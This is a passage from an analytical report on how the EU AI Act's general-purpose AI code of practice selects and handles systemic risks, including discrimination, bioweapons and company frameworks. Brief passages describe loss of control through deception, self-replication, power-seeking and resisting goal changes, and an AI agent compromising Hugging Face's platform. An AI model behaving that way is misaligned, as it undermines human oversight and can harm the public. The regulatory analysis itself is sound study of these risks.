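The first draft mentioned sexual images only in a question to readers about how the list should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and with intimate images that people make or share without the subject's consent. The second draft put both among the additional risks to fundamental rights, and the third kept them in the equivalent group, which carried a weaker duty. Neither is a specified risk in the final code, so providers have to consider them under the broad types of risk.

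No one disputed that this harm is serious or that it happens. Hacker and colleagues cite the controversy over images of both kinds from Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, as an example of harassment on an industrial scale. The legal difficulty is that people can make such images with models that are far from the most advanced, so it is hard to call the risk "specific to" high-impact capabilities. The same condition caused the trouble over discrimination.

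### The selection criteria

The first draft did not explain how the drafters had chosen the six types of risk, and it asked readers which criteria would be relevant. The second draft set out three groups of criteria.

The first group repeated most of the definition in Article 3(65).

The second group concerned the nature of the harm:

- it can happen quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can respond
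- it can compound or set off further harm
- it is very hard or impossible to reverse
- a few people or a few events can cause a great deal of it

The third group of criteria was practical. Under "coverage", the drafters asked whether major international documents recognised the risk well enough. They named the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, the interim international scientific report on AI safety, an interim report by a United Nations advisory body and a paper by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They also asked whether a provider could meaningfully assess the risk with methods that existed or that someone could reasonably develop. They noted that a provider might be able to assess some risks without being able to reduce them. The last practical criterion, "established practice", meant that providers, scientists or others had already shown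 that they could assess at least some aspects of the risk.

The draft did not score individual risks, so readers could not check how the drafters had weighed the criteria against each other. But the criteria suit some risks better than others. An engineered virus meets all four criteria in the second group. Discrimination by a widely used model fits that group less well, because it usually builds up slowly through thousands of separate decisions and no small group has to cause it. It meets the practical criteria more easily, since researchers have tested language models for bias for years and recital 110 of the Act names it as a risk that international approaches have identified.

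Relying on "established practice" favours the risks that large developers already test for, so a danger they have ignored is less likely to get onto the list. But there was a good reason for it. The duties were due to apply from August 2025, and an obligation to measure something that nobody could yet measure would have produced little except paperwork.

The third draft dropped the practical criteria. The drafters wrote that these might change over time and depend on a signatory's situation. Both points are true, but the criteria they removed included the ones that discrimination met best. In December the drafters had thought that discrimination belonged on the list. In March they cited no new evidence about bias, but they had changed how much weight they gave to the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities".

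### The AI Office's doubts about putting the list in a code

The second draft also contained an information box from the AI Office, directly above the list of risks. The AI Office accepted that the Act calls for codes of practice to identify the types of systemic risk, but pointed out that systemic risk is a fundamental notion in the Act and must be applied "in a uniform manner across all providers, beyond Signatories of the Code". It said that some of the selection criteria and the lists "might ultimately be better placed" in its guidelines.

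Two companies could sell equally capable models and have the same duty under Article 55, but work from different lists of risks. One might sign the code and assess the code's selected risks. The other might not sign, read Article 3(65) for itself and decide that manipulation isn't systemic. Guidelines would at least have told both companies how the Commission reads the definition.

This did not happen. In March 2025 the European Commission announced guidance on the scope of the rules and listed expected topics, such as the meaning of "provider" and the exemption for open-source models. The list of risks was not among them, although the announcement did not rule out other topics. The guidelines of July 2025 interpret the definition in places, as the previous section described, but the four specified risks stayed in the code. The AI Office had identified the difficulty seven months before the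 final text but did not resolve it.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

The third draft drew the strongest protest of the process. Within weeks, the eight negotiators mentioned in the previous section wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of the file, that voluntary treatment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement". They warned of deep disruption if the most influential providers adopted more extreme political positions, facilitated foreign interference or contributed to discrimination. They argued, citing case law, that a code may not rewrite what lawmakers have agreed, and asked Virkkunen to reject the code if necessary.

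The negotiators based their main argument about scope on a comparison with the Digital Services Act. Once a large online platform falls under the strictest part of that law, it has to assess every systemic risk the law describes, whether or not the risk is specific to large platforms. They thought the AI Act works the same way, with no further test once a model is in the upper level.

The letter is good evidence of what these eight people believed they had agreed, but weaker evidence of what the law means, because courts start from the text and the trilogues left no public record to compare the letter with. The letter quotes the definition of systemic risk from the list of protected interests onward, leaving out the opening words, "specific to the high-impact capabilities". The drafters relied on those words, which have no equivalent in the Digital Services Act.

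Organisations that had taken part in the drafting objected too. CAIDP, a policy centre in three of the four working groups, complained that the draft had downgraded fundamental rights risks to "optional". CDT pointed to recital 110, which names both bias and privacy.

In a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), civil society groups described the practical consequences. Outside assessors would look only at the risks the provider had identified. If a company that built a product on the model asked for information about bias, the provider could answer that it had not selected that risk and so had nothing to share. The groups also thought the code would be a poor basis for a later technical standard, because it mentioned fundamental rights only for information. These points are strong because they don't depend on how anyone reads Article 3(65). The choice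 of risks affects nearly every later step in the code.

5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) followed in April and argued that the omission could mislead providers into thinking the four selected risks were all that the Act required them to address. The letter also argued that risks to fundamental rights are linked to how a developer trains and fine-tunes a model, and that it therefore makes no sense to leave them to the companies that use the model.

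Assessing these risks was not quite as voluntary as critics maintained. The third draft stated that signatories "shall additionally select" other systemic risks if they could reasonably foresee them. But the provider itself would judge what was foreseeable and what was specific to high-impact capabilities, so a company that preferred to leave out discrimination would have had little trouble finding grounds to do so. In their notes on the changes, the drafters described the extra risks as ones that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". A provider that selected discrimination would also have had less to do for that risk, because the draft required measurable risk tiers only for the four risks it had itself selected.

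### The drafters' reasons

The drafters gave two reasons for the shorter list. They wanted it to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and they found that other rules dealt better with some of the risks they had considered earlier. The rules they named were the Act's own chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (the EU's privacy law), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. They stressed that they considered the omitted risks serious.

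The first reason is the better one. The wording of the definition supports it, as the previous section explained, at least for models that are in the upper level because of their capabilities. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs describe the chapter as a way for providers of the most advanced models, such as OpenAI's o3, to comply. A list for so few companies can reasonably focus on what their models can do that other models can't.

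The second reason has no basis in Article 3(65), which does not exclude a risk because another law also covers it. The drafters also applied this reason inconsistently. They kept manipulation on the list although the Act already bans certain manipulative techniques, and the third draft even cited the Commission's guidelines on that ban to explain harmful manipulation. Hacker and colleagues add that the manipulation entry overlaps with the risks that platforms must assess under the Digital Services Act. It is hard to see why existing rules on discrimination should have been an obstacle when the ban on manipulative techniques was not.

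The drafters also said they did not want the list to be final. They wrote that the rest of the code could accommodate further risks, which would avoid "locking in an inappropriately small set" at a time of great uncertainty. That is a fair answer to the charge that they had declared discrimination harmless, but it does not address the joint letter's point about assessors and customers, who need a provider to have already selected a risk.

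### Industry's case for a short list

Industry generally held that the code should not create duties beyond what the Act explicitly requires. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* reports that civil society organisations, by contrast, wanted stronger measures, such as mandatory external assessments. Tech Policy Press reports that a participant in a meeting under the Chatham House Rule, which keeps speakers anonymous, spoke of a need to reduce the requirements on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation.

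Hacker and colleagues note that a wider list would also have brought more uncertainty and made costs harder for providers to calculate. A model's developer can hire chemists to test whether it helps people make nerve agents, and the result is much the same whoever uses the model later. But whether the model discriminates depends on the task, the data and the people affected, most of which the developer never sees. A bank that uses the model to sort loan applications knows far more about all three than the developer does.

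This argument is persuasive about measuring the final harm, but less so as a reason to do nothing at the level of the model. A developer can measure whether its model writes worse references for people with certain names, and no bank can retrain the model if it does. The second draft had allowed for such partial assessments by noting that a provider may be able to assess a risk it cannot reduce.

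### Hugging Face and the charge of speculation

Not all companies wanted the list of risks that suited the largest developers. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), published a week before the second draft, criticised the first draft for giving too much prominence to "remote and speculative" risks. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share models and data. Many of them are small firms or volunteers, so it had an interest in rules they could afford to follow.

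Hugging Face assessed the six types of risk one by one. It argued that recent research showed help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons was still a remote concern, and that manipulation depended too much on context for anyone to test it in the model alone. It said loss of control had no clear definition and no explanation of how the harm would happen. It did not consider automated AI research a risk in itself, but something that at most made other risks worse. It found a stronger basis for including cyber offence and discrimination, although it doubted that developers could tie either to measurable features of a model.

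It argued that the list missed unintentional harm from careless commercial use on a huge scale. One of its examples was AI-generated code causing a global computer outage like the one that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused in 2024. It proposed a list based on how harm arises: unsuitable use in critical settings, threats to information security that come with scale, and abuse that AI makes much cheaper. Independent researchers would lead the work, and developers would mainly supply information.

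Hugging Face also suspected that the draft listed these risks because several large developers had already published safety policies on them and would accept them more readily than risks defined by someone else. Nothing in the drafts proves this, but the criterion of established practice, which appeared a week later, gives it some support. Small developers would then have to pay for tests that their larger rivals already ran.

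The company held to its view. In another post, also titled *EU AI Act*, it called the third draft's four selected risks a "fundamental issue" and said cyber offence was by far the most concrete of them.

Part of this criticism now looks weaker. In December 2024, there seemed to be no account of how loss of control would come about. There was one by July 2026, when an AI agent compromised Hugging Face's own platform and experts saw loss of control as one of the dangers in the incident. The complaint about what the list left out has held up better. The Grok case involved ordinary commercial use of a popular product, and none of the four specified risks clearly covers it.

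Hugging Face and the civil society groups both thought the list too narrow and too close to the priorities of the large laboratories, but they differed on discrimination. The groups wanted providers to assess it in every case, while Hugging Face questioned how well anyone could assess it without knowing where a model would be used.

### The research available to the drafters

Two studies by overlapping teams appeared as drafting began. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, was lead author of both.

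*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, the review mentioned in the previous section, is dated eight days after the first draft. Its team searched three academic databases and found 1,781 documents. Removing duplicates left 1,452, and three researchers independently read every title and abstract. They checked 112 more closely and kept 86. From these they drew up 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources (factors that contribute to a risk), ranging from biased training data to competition between developers.

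The 13 categories are control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. The code's four specified risks all have rough counterparts among them. Loss of control matches "control", cyberattacks come under "security", weapons come under "warfare", and manipulation falls between "information" and "democracy". More than half of the categories have no matching specified risk. Automated AI research had its own entry in the first draft but appears in neither the categories nor the 50 sources.

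The study describes the risks academics had written about, and its team deliberately did not judge how plausible any of them were. Academics may often discuss an unlikely risk or overlook an urgent one, so the study does not show that the drafters should have had 13 entries. The team listed the categories alphabetically because their relative importance may vary between contexts and over time. It chose its search terms after a brief look at the literature, and for this first version it quickly read the 86 documents, many of which had not gone through peer review.

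The study found that systemic risks are mostly cumulative and resemble climate change more than a sudden accident. The drafters' criteria were close to the opposite, favouring risks that develop quickly and risks where a small group can have a large impact. Neither approach is wrong, but a list of fast-moving risks will leave out most of what this literature calls systemic.

The other study, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), has the same date as the first draft. In it, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 experts how well 27 safety measures would work against four risks taken from the Act: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and harmful bias and discrimination. The experts rated three measures highest across all four risks.

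| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce the risk, lowest and highest of the four |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Audits by third parties before release | 62–87% |

The survey did not cover which risks belong on a list, so it cannot settle the dispute. But for each of the four risks, including discrimination, at least 70% of the experts thought that an assessment before release would help. This suggests that most of them thought providers could do something useful about discrimination, which weakens one argument for leaving it out. These are opinions, however, given on the assumption that the law would require the measures and that providers would carry them out well. Only about 8% of the experts came from industry.

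After the code was finished, 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even if people took practical steps to reduce the dangers, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Only the first two are close to the code's specified risks. The experts also put the chance above 5% for all 24 risks, so the study is stronger evidence against a narrow list than for including any particular risk.

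### What the final text gave each side

Hacker and colleagues call the final appendix a compromise for the time being. Critics of the third draft got the five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and a process that requires providers to consider all five. CSET likewise describes a chapter in which providers always assess four risks and must look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. Under the final text, a risk may also grow with a model's reach, which CDT had wanted to count, but reach is only a "contributing" characteristic of systemic risk, while being specific to high-impact capabilities is an essential one.

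Advocates of a short list got the four specified risks, unchanged since March. Discrimination did not return to the list. Of the four entries, only the one on manipulation refers to fundamental rights, and Hacker and colleagues consider that reference very limited. Hugging Face got the least of what it wanted. All the risks it had called speculative stayed mandatory, and its proposal to organise the list by how harm arises had no visible effect.

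For risks outside the four, the final text is stricter than the third draft and roughly as strict as the second. Hacker and colleagues doubt that this indirect route will have much effect, and they are unsure whether providers and the AI Office will actually consider discrimination, false information or the environment. The final text is still weaker on discrimination than the December 2024 draft, under which a provider could not have ruled it out as a systemic risk.

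## How a provider identifies systemic risks under the final code

Measure 2.1 of the code sets out how a signatory identifies its model's systemic risks, and it now determines whether a provider has to assess discrimination. The signatory lists candidate risks and decides which are systemic for its model. It also adds the four specified risks without assessing whether they are systemic.

In the final chapter by Samwald and colleagues, identification is the first of four steps. The signatory then analyses each risk, decides whether it is acceptable and, if it isn't, adds safeguards and starts again from identification. The signatory must go through the whole process before it places a model on the market, and again after a serious incident or a large change in how people use the model. For its most capable models, it must normally do so at least every six months, although it can reuse earlier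 work that is still valid.

The signatory gives the AI Office two documents. The Framework is the signatory's general policy for managing systemic risks, and the Model Report is its account of the risks of one model.

### The open route

The signatory first lists risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic", which is a low bar. The list must cover the five broad types of risk from Article 3(65), and the signatory must draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1. The examples include major accidents, the concentration of power and sexual images of children, as well as risks to public mental health, non-discrimination, privacy, economic security and non-human welfare.

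A signatory must also take three kinds of information into account. The first is general research, such as literature reviews, incident databases and interviews with people affected by models. The second is what the signatory knows about its own model and similar ones, including near misses. The third is anything relevant that the AI Office, the Scientific Panel or a body endorsed by the AI Office has published or told the signatory. The AI Office can therefore alert a signatory to a danger, but the signatory only has to take the information into account.

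The signatory then analyses the nature and sources of each candidate risk and uses that analysis to decide which are systemic. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes this decision as a test against the Act's criteria: the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant market impact and spread across the value chain. The measure states this test less explicitly, but Appendix 1.2 calls the three characteristics "essential", so a risk that lacks one of them probably cannot qualify.

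The appendix makes a small change to the third criterion. Article 3(65) can be read as requiring that the *risk* can spread along the value chain, whereas the appendix requires that its *impact* can. This slightly strengthens the earlier argument that a virus made with one chatbot falls outside the definition. The argument would make little difference for a specified risk, because the signatory must include it anyway. For other risks, the code's glossary gives precedence to the Act's definition.

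Six "contributing" characteristics also inform the decision:

- the risk grows with a model's capabilities, or may emerge at the frontier
- it grows with a model's reach
- it can materialise faster than anyone can respond
- it can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions
- its effects are very hard or impossible to reverse
- a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm

The code has no rule for weighing the six contributing characteristics. A risk must have all three essential characteristics to be systemic, but it can be systemic even if it is slow and reversible.

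Hacker and colleagues would judge whether a risk is "specific" to a model's capabilities by comparing the risk in advanced and weaker models. But the first item on the list makes growth with capabilities only a contributing characteristic, so "specific" presumably means something more. The growth may have to be large, or the drafters may have repeated themselves.

### Where a risk can come from

Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk in three groups and leaves room for others.

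| Group | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities (14) | What a model can do | Operating autonomously, persuading people, using tools, automating AI research |
| Propensities (10) | What a model tends to do | Inventing facts, discriminatory bias, resisting changes to its goals |
| Affordances and context (13) | What a model's setup and surroundings make possible | Access to infrastructure, number of users, safeguards that attackers can remove |

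A source of systemic risk is not itself a systemic risk, so listing discriminatory bias as a source leaves open whether discrimination is one. The list of capabilities also includes any that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", which makes it harder to argue that rights are unrelated to a model's capabilities.

The code treats loss of control as a systemic risk for every signatory, even though it can also come from propensities, such as misalignment with human intent. So a provider can't conclude that bias fails the essential test just because bias is a propensity and the test concerns capabilities.

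### The four specified risks

Appendix 1.4 defines the risks on the fixed route. A signatory must include chemical weapons even if its model is very poor at chemistry, although the signatory may then find that the risk is very low.

**Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks** are the risks of a model enabling attacks or accidents of these kinds. The entry covers every step from designing a weapon or dangerous material to using it. It includes making such work significantly easier to start for malicious novices who otherwise could not, and significantly increasing the harm that malicious experts could already do. Because the entry also mentions accidents, the risk does not require a malicious user.

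**Cyber offence** has the same two parts, but the attacks must be large-scale and sophisticated. The examples are finding software flaws automatically, writing code that exploits them, carrying out an operation and scaling up attacks. The entry clearly covers help with shutting down a region's electricity grid, but not help with guessing a classmate's password.

**Loss of control** means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication, power-seeking and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI. Unlike the other three entries, this one doesn't depend on what a model enables someone to do. It also doesn't specify what harm must follow, so the provider has to work that out when it estimates severity.

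**Harmful manipulation** means enabling the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets must be large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The entry emphasises conversations over several turns and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. "Strategic" suggests a purpose, so a chatbot that gives voters the wrong polling date by mistake probably doesn't qualify. A hiring tool that undervalues some applicants doesn't qualify either, because it isn't used to change what anyone believes or does. The entry mentions protected characteristics, but covers only their use to manipulate people.

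Terms such as "significantly" and "large-scale" leave a good deal to the provider, which has to turn them into tests and thresholds.

### From an identified risk to a decision on release

Once a risk is on the list, the signatory handles it the same way whichever route put it there. Measure 2.2 requires scenarios for how the risk might materialise, as many and as detailed as appropriate. The signatory then gathers information, tests the model and works out how each scenario could lead to harm.

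The tests must be at least state of the art and include open-ended exploration, because a fixed set of questions can miss unexpected behaviour. Testers must also bring out the model's full abilities at least as well as its likely misusers could. The code suggests 20 business days is enough time for most tests. Independent outside evaluators must test the model too, unless the signatory has searched and found no qualified ones, or can show that the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed as acceptable.

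Under Measure 3.4, the signatory estimates the probability and severity of harm. It can express the result as a word such as "moderate", as a matrix that combines likelihood with impact, or as a percentage for probability and an amount in euros for damage. Two signatories can therefore both follow the measure and produce estimates that are not directly comparable.

Even numerical scores depend heavily on how people combine them. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, sorted 19 public benchmarks under the four specified risks and ran them on 18 models. When they switched from average to worst-case results, the scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Although benchmark scores are not estimates of probability and severity, a provider that relies on them also has to choose between average and worst-case results, and the code does not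 specify which to use.

Measure 4.1 covers how a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, and it treats the four specified risks differently from other systemic risks. For each specified risk, the signatory must define measurable risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from the AI evaluation group METR, gives an example in which a model reaches a cyber tier if it can succeed half the time on offensive problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

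Tiers are also the default for an unlisted risk, but the signatory may use other appropriate criteria if tiers do not suit the risk. This exception makes sense for bias, because a model that gets better at reading job applications may become either more or less fair. Capability tiers would therefore measure the risk of bias poorly, unlike the risk of biological weapons, where a more capable model is generally more useful to a weapon-maker.

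The signatory chooses its own tiers and criteria and must justify them in its Framework. CSET considers it a safeguard that the signatory does this in advance, because it then cannot simply adjust its tolerance when a release is near. The signatory can still update the Framework, but must record what it changed and why. It must also add a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimate the model, safeguards that fail and abilities that improve later.

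A signatory may proceed only if it finds each systemic risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses for when a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system and the provider wants to advance its own capabilities in response. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the AI Office told signatories at a July 2026 meeting that providers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

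### An example: help with biological weapons

Suppose a signatory is preparing to release a model that can advise on laboratory work. Forty recruitment firms also plan to use the model in hiring software. The signatory has to consider both biological weapons and discrimination. The figures in this example are invented.

The code already classes biological weapons as a systemic risk, so the signatory does not decide whether they are one. It writes two scenarios, one in which the model helps a novice complete a step they would otherwise have failed, and one in which it helps a trained biologist make a disease more dangerous.

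To test the first scenario, the signatory recruits 100 people without laboratory training and gives them a harmless stand-in task. Fifty can use only the internet, and 4 of them succeed. The other 50 can also use a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and 11 of them succeed. The Framework sets the first tier at 15 successes with the model's help, with a safety margin of 5. The signatory therefore treats any result of 10 or more as reaching the tier, which includes this model's 11.

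The Framework also has a higher tier for the trained biologist, which the model has not reached. But the signatory cannot release the model yet, because its Framework requires a first-tier model to have a filter on dangerous biological advice and restricts unfiltered access to vetted researchers. The signatory adds both safeguards and repeats the process, with testers now trying to get round the filter. If they fail and the remaining risk meets the Framework's criteria, the signatory can find that risk acceptable.

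Another signatory could have tested graduate students, or used written questions without human volunteers. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report by the research organisation GovAI, finds that differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats already make biological evaluations hard to compare. It also finds that providers have paid less consistent attention to trusted access programmes than to ordinary release. The vetted researchers in the example are in such a programme, so the signatory should assess their unfiltered access as well as the filtered public version.

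### The same model and discrimination in hiring

The signatory would consider discrimination through the open route. It would struggle to leave discrimination off the first list, because non-discrimination is one of the examples it must draw on and there is published research on bias in language models. The firms' plans to use the model in hiring are also relevant information.

The analysis of its nature gives a mixed result. The bias could clearly spread through the value chain, since forty products would inherit it, and the risk grows with reach. A rejected applicant may never learn why, which makes the harm hard to undo. But the harm probably builds up slowly, and whether it has a market impact depends on the disputed meaning of "market" described earlier.

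The signatory is most likely to exclude the risk at the next stage, when it decides whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. In the earlier dialect example, the signatory can exclude the bias if its model and a much weaker one both wrongly mark down 5 in 100 applicants, but it can hardly do so if its own model marks down 15 and the weaker one 5. The negotiators' *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* would keep the risk in both cases.

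A fair comparison needs careful tests, but the code requires state-of-the-art tests only for risks that the signatory has already identified as systemic. A signatory could exclude discrimination after reading a few papers, and so never measure the bias in its own model. Two recitals weigh against this. The first allows less advanced methods where they can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk, and the second invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. Under the second recital, signatories should also extrapolate from current adoption rates, so a provider should consider how many firms may use the model next year.

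If the signatory identifies discrimination as a systemic risk, it has to write a scenario, such as the forty products rejecting dialect speakers in several countries for a year before anyone notices. It could test the model on pairs of applications that differ only in dialect and set a maximum gap of 2 in 100 as its criterion. If the gap were 15 in 100, it would have to retrain the model or restrict its use in hiring until the gap was small enough. The signatory doesn't have to take any of these steps if it excludes the risk.

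### Who decides

The signatory decides which risks to list. The AI Office does not approve the list before the model's release, and the code does not specify who inside the company must approve leaving a risk out.

Measure 8.1 requires the company to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking its work on systemic risk. Under the arrangement the code presumes sufficient, the executives who manage the risks also run activities such as research or product development. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, is responsible for supporting and monitoring the work on systemic risk, including conducting risk assessments, and a board committee oversees it. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret these rules, focuses on Measure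 8.1 because it finds that this measure most needs clarification.

In the example, the head of product might lose forty customers if the company restricted the model's use in hiring. Separating the roles helps here only if the risk officer decides whether discrimination is a systemic risk, and the code lets the company choose who decides.

### What the Model Report must say

Measure 7.3 requires much less information about a risk that the signatory has excluded.

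| Content of the Model Report | Biological weapons | Discrimination, if systemic | Discrimination, if excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the signatory went through the open route | Not applicable | Yes | Yes |
| Assumptions about how people will use the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Estimate of probability and severity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each test | Yes | Yes | No |
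| Detailed reasons why the risk is acceptable (Measure 7.2) | Yes | Yes | No |

The measure requires the results of the identification and "any information relevant to understanding them". It does not expressly require a list of rejected candidates with a reason for each, but the AI Office can hardly understand results that omit discrimination without knowing why the signatory left it out. A signatory that wanted to say as little as possible might still describe its process in a paragraph and leave out the 5-in-100 comparison.

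The August 2025 version of METR's template shows a better practice, in which the hypothetical developer promises to publish which risks it considered and why it included or excluded them. But the template also shows how easily a risk can be left out. The August version's examples of unlisted risks don't include discrimination or privacy, and the November version gives no examples at that stage. METR does not present the template as its recommendation or guarantee that it complies with the code.

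A signatory normally gives the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, with an interim version in the meantime. The interim version must justify accepting the systemic risks but need not describe how the signatory identified them. The model could therefore be in use for three weeks before the AI Office learned how the signatory had ruled out discrimination as a systemic risk.

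Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers do not have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing *as decisions*, even though these choices affect how safe a model is. This claim is slightly too strong for signatories of the code, because Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and give them to the AI Office on request. Leaving discrimination out of the systemic risks identified for a model for forty recruitment firms is surely a key decision, but the AI Office has to know enough to ask about it.

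### The guard against convenient exclusions

Recital (i) of the code requires signatories to interpret Appendix 1 in good faith where there is doubt, in light of the Act's definitions of "risk" and "systemic risk". Signatories also recognise that the purpose of the commitments is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A provider that excluded discrimination merely because it is not one of the four specified risks would be ignoring both the open route and this recital.

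The recital helps less when the provider has a real argument for its exclusion. The definition of risk in Article 3(2) is a reason to take a likely harm to many applicants seriously. But the provider based its exclusion on the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which are part of Article 3(65). A provider acting in good faith can't use those words as a pretext, but the requirement of good faith doesn't settle which reading of "specific" is right.

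Signatories also agree to interpret the chapter in accordance with AI Office guidance, so the AI Office could settle more of this by explaining how it reads the word. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs similarly asked the Commission to publish enforcement priorities stating that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. Such guidance would support the exclusion when the rate is 5 in 100 for both models, but the provider would still need to know how much worse its model would have to be than the weaker one before the bias counted.

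## How precise the four named risks are in practice

Every signatory must assess all four specified risks, so it can't skip cyber offence by arguing that the attacks its model could support are too crude to count as "sophisticated". The vague words in the definitions matter later, when the signatory writes scenarios, chooses tests and sets the risk tiers that trigger further safeguards. The code requires measurable tiers for these four risks but lets each company decide where to set them. Company frameworks are therefore the best place to see whether anyone can use the definitions to determine that a model has reached a given tier.

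### The frameworks of three signatories

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025 it also published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, California's new law on frontier AI, and "other regulatory requirements".

OpenAI has made the same split. It kept its voluntary Preparedness Framework and added a *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026). The new document serves both as its framework under the Californian law and as the public summary of the Framework that the code requires.

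Google DeepMind has a single document, its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI's team tentatively welcomes this and argues that the other two companies did not need separate documents.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified risks covered | All four | All four | All four, with loss of control under "misalignment" |
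| Tier for chemical and biological weapons | A "tiered system", with the levels in the framework and not in the company's overview | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Tier for harmful manipulation | Within the same tiered system | None in the public summary | One level, marked "exploratory" |
| Unlisted risk named as systemic | None in the overview | None | None, but its levels also cover faster AI research |

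The legal documents cover more risks than the voluntary ones. According to Anthropic's overview of July 2026, the thresholds in its voluntary policy concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. They don't include cyberattacks or manipulation, which Anthropic's compliance framework covers.

None of the three names a fifth systemic risk. Anthropic also studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity, but its overview lists these separately from the risks in the compliance framework. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. These are only examples of severe harm, but they make it easy to overlook the biased hiring model from earlier sections, which could reject thousands of people without causing any single incident.

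Google DeepMind goes further than the code in one respect, by setting a level for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, even if nobody has lost control of them. The code's first draft treated such acceleration as a risk, but the final text does not clearly do so.

### How much help is "significant"?

The entries on weapons and cyber offence both include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors. To apply this, a provider has to decide who is getting help, what they could have done without the model and how large the difference must be.

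OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its model with a world without generative AI. The two baselines are similar, and both are fixed. A fixed baseline is sensible because if companies compared each new model with last year's, every model might add only a little risk, and the total could grow for years without any model crossing a risk threshold.

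However, Google DeepMind does consider today's models when it decides whether to accept a risk. It reasons that its release probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. The AI Office has told signatories to use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances. Google DeepMind's text does not include that condition.

The companies also have different people in mind. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so a biology graduate might qualify. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors", which describes resources more than skill. A trial with schoolteachers and one with biology graduates could therefore produce different results for the same model.

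The amount of assistance is the hardest part to judge. In the invented trial from the previous section, the model raised the novices' success rate from 4 in 50 to 11 in 50, or by 14 percentage points. With so few people, a standard 95% confidence interval for that rise runs from about 0 to 28 points. The company would have to decide whether this is "meaningful" assistance, and OpenAI's tier has no numerical threshold for that.

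Google DeepMind's wording also requires the company to estimate expected harm from successes in a laboratory. Suppose that 20 people a year try to make such a weapon, that 1 in 100 of those who get past the laboratory step complete all the others, and that each attack kills 1,000 people. The model then adds 20 × 0.14 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 28 expected deaths a year. If only 1 in 1,000 complete the other steps, it adds 2.8. The company would need to know which figure is closer to the truth and whether either counts as "severe scale".

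Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls estimates of this kind "highly uncertain" because historical and empirical data are so scarce. The company still uses them to decide which scenarios to prioritise. That seems reasonable, since a rough estimate can be good enough to rank two dangers but not to set a threshold.

Google DeepMind also has a lower level for weapons, covering harm that is "significant but not severe". The GovAI reviewer points out that the framework never explains the difference. The difference matters because only the higher level requires a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release.

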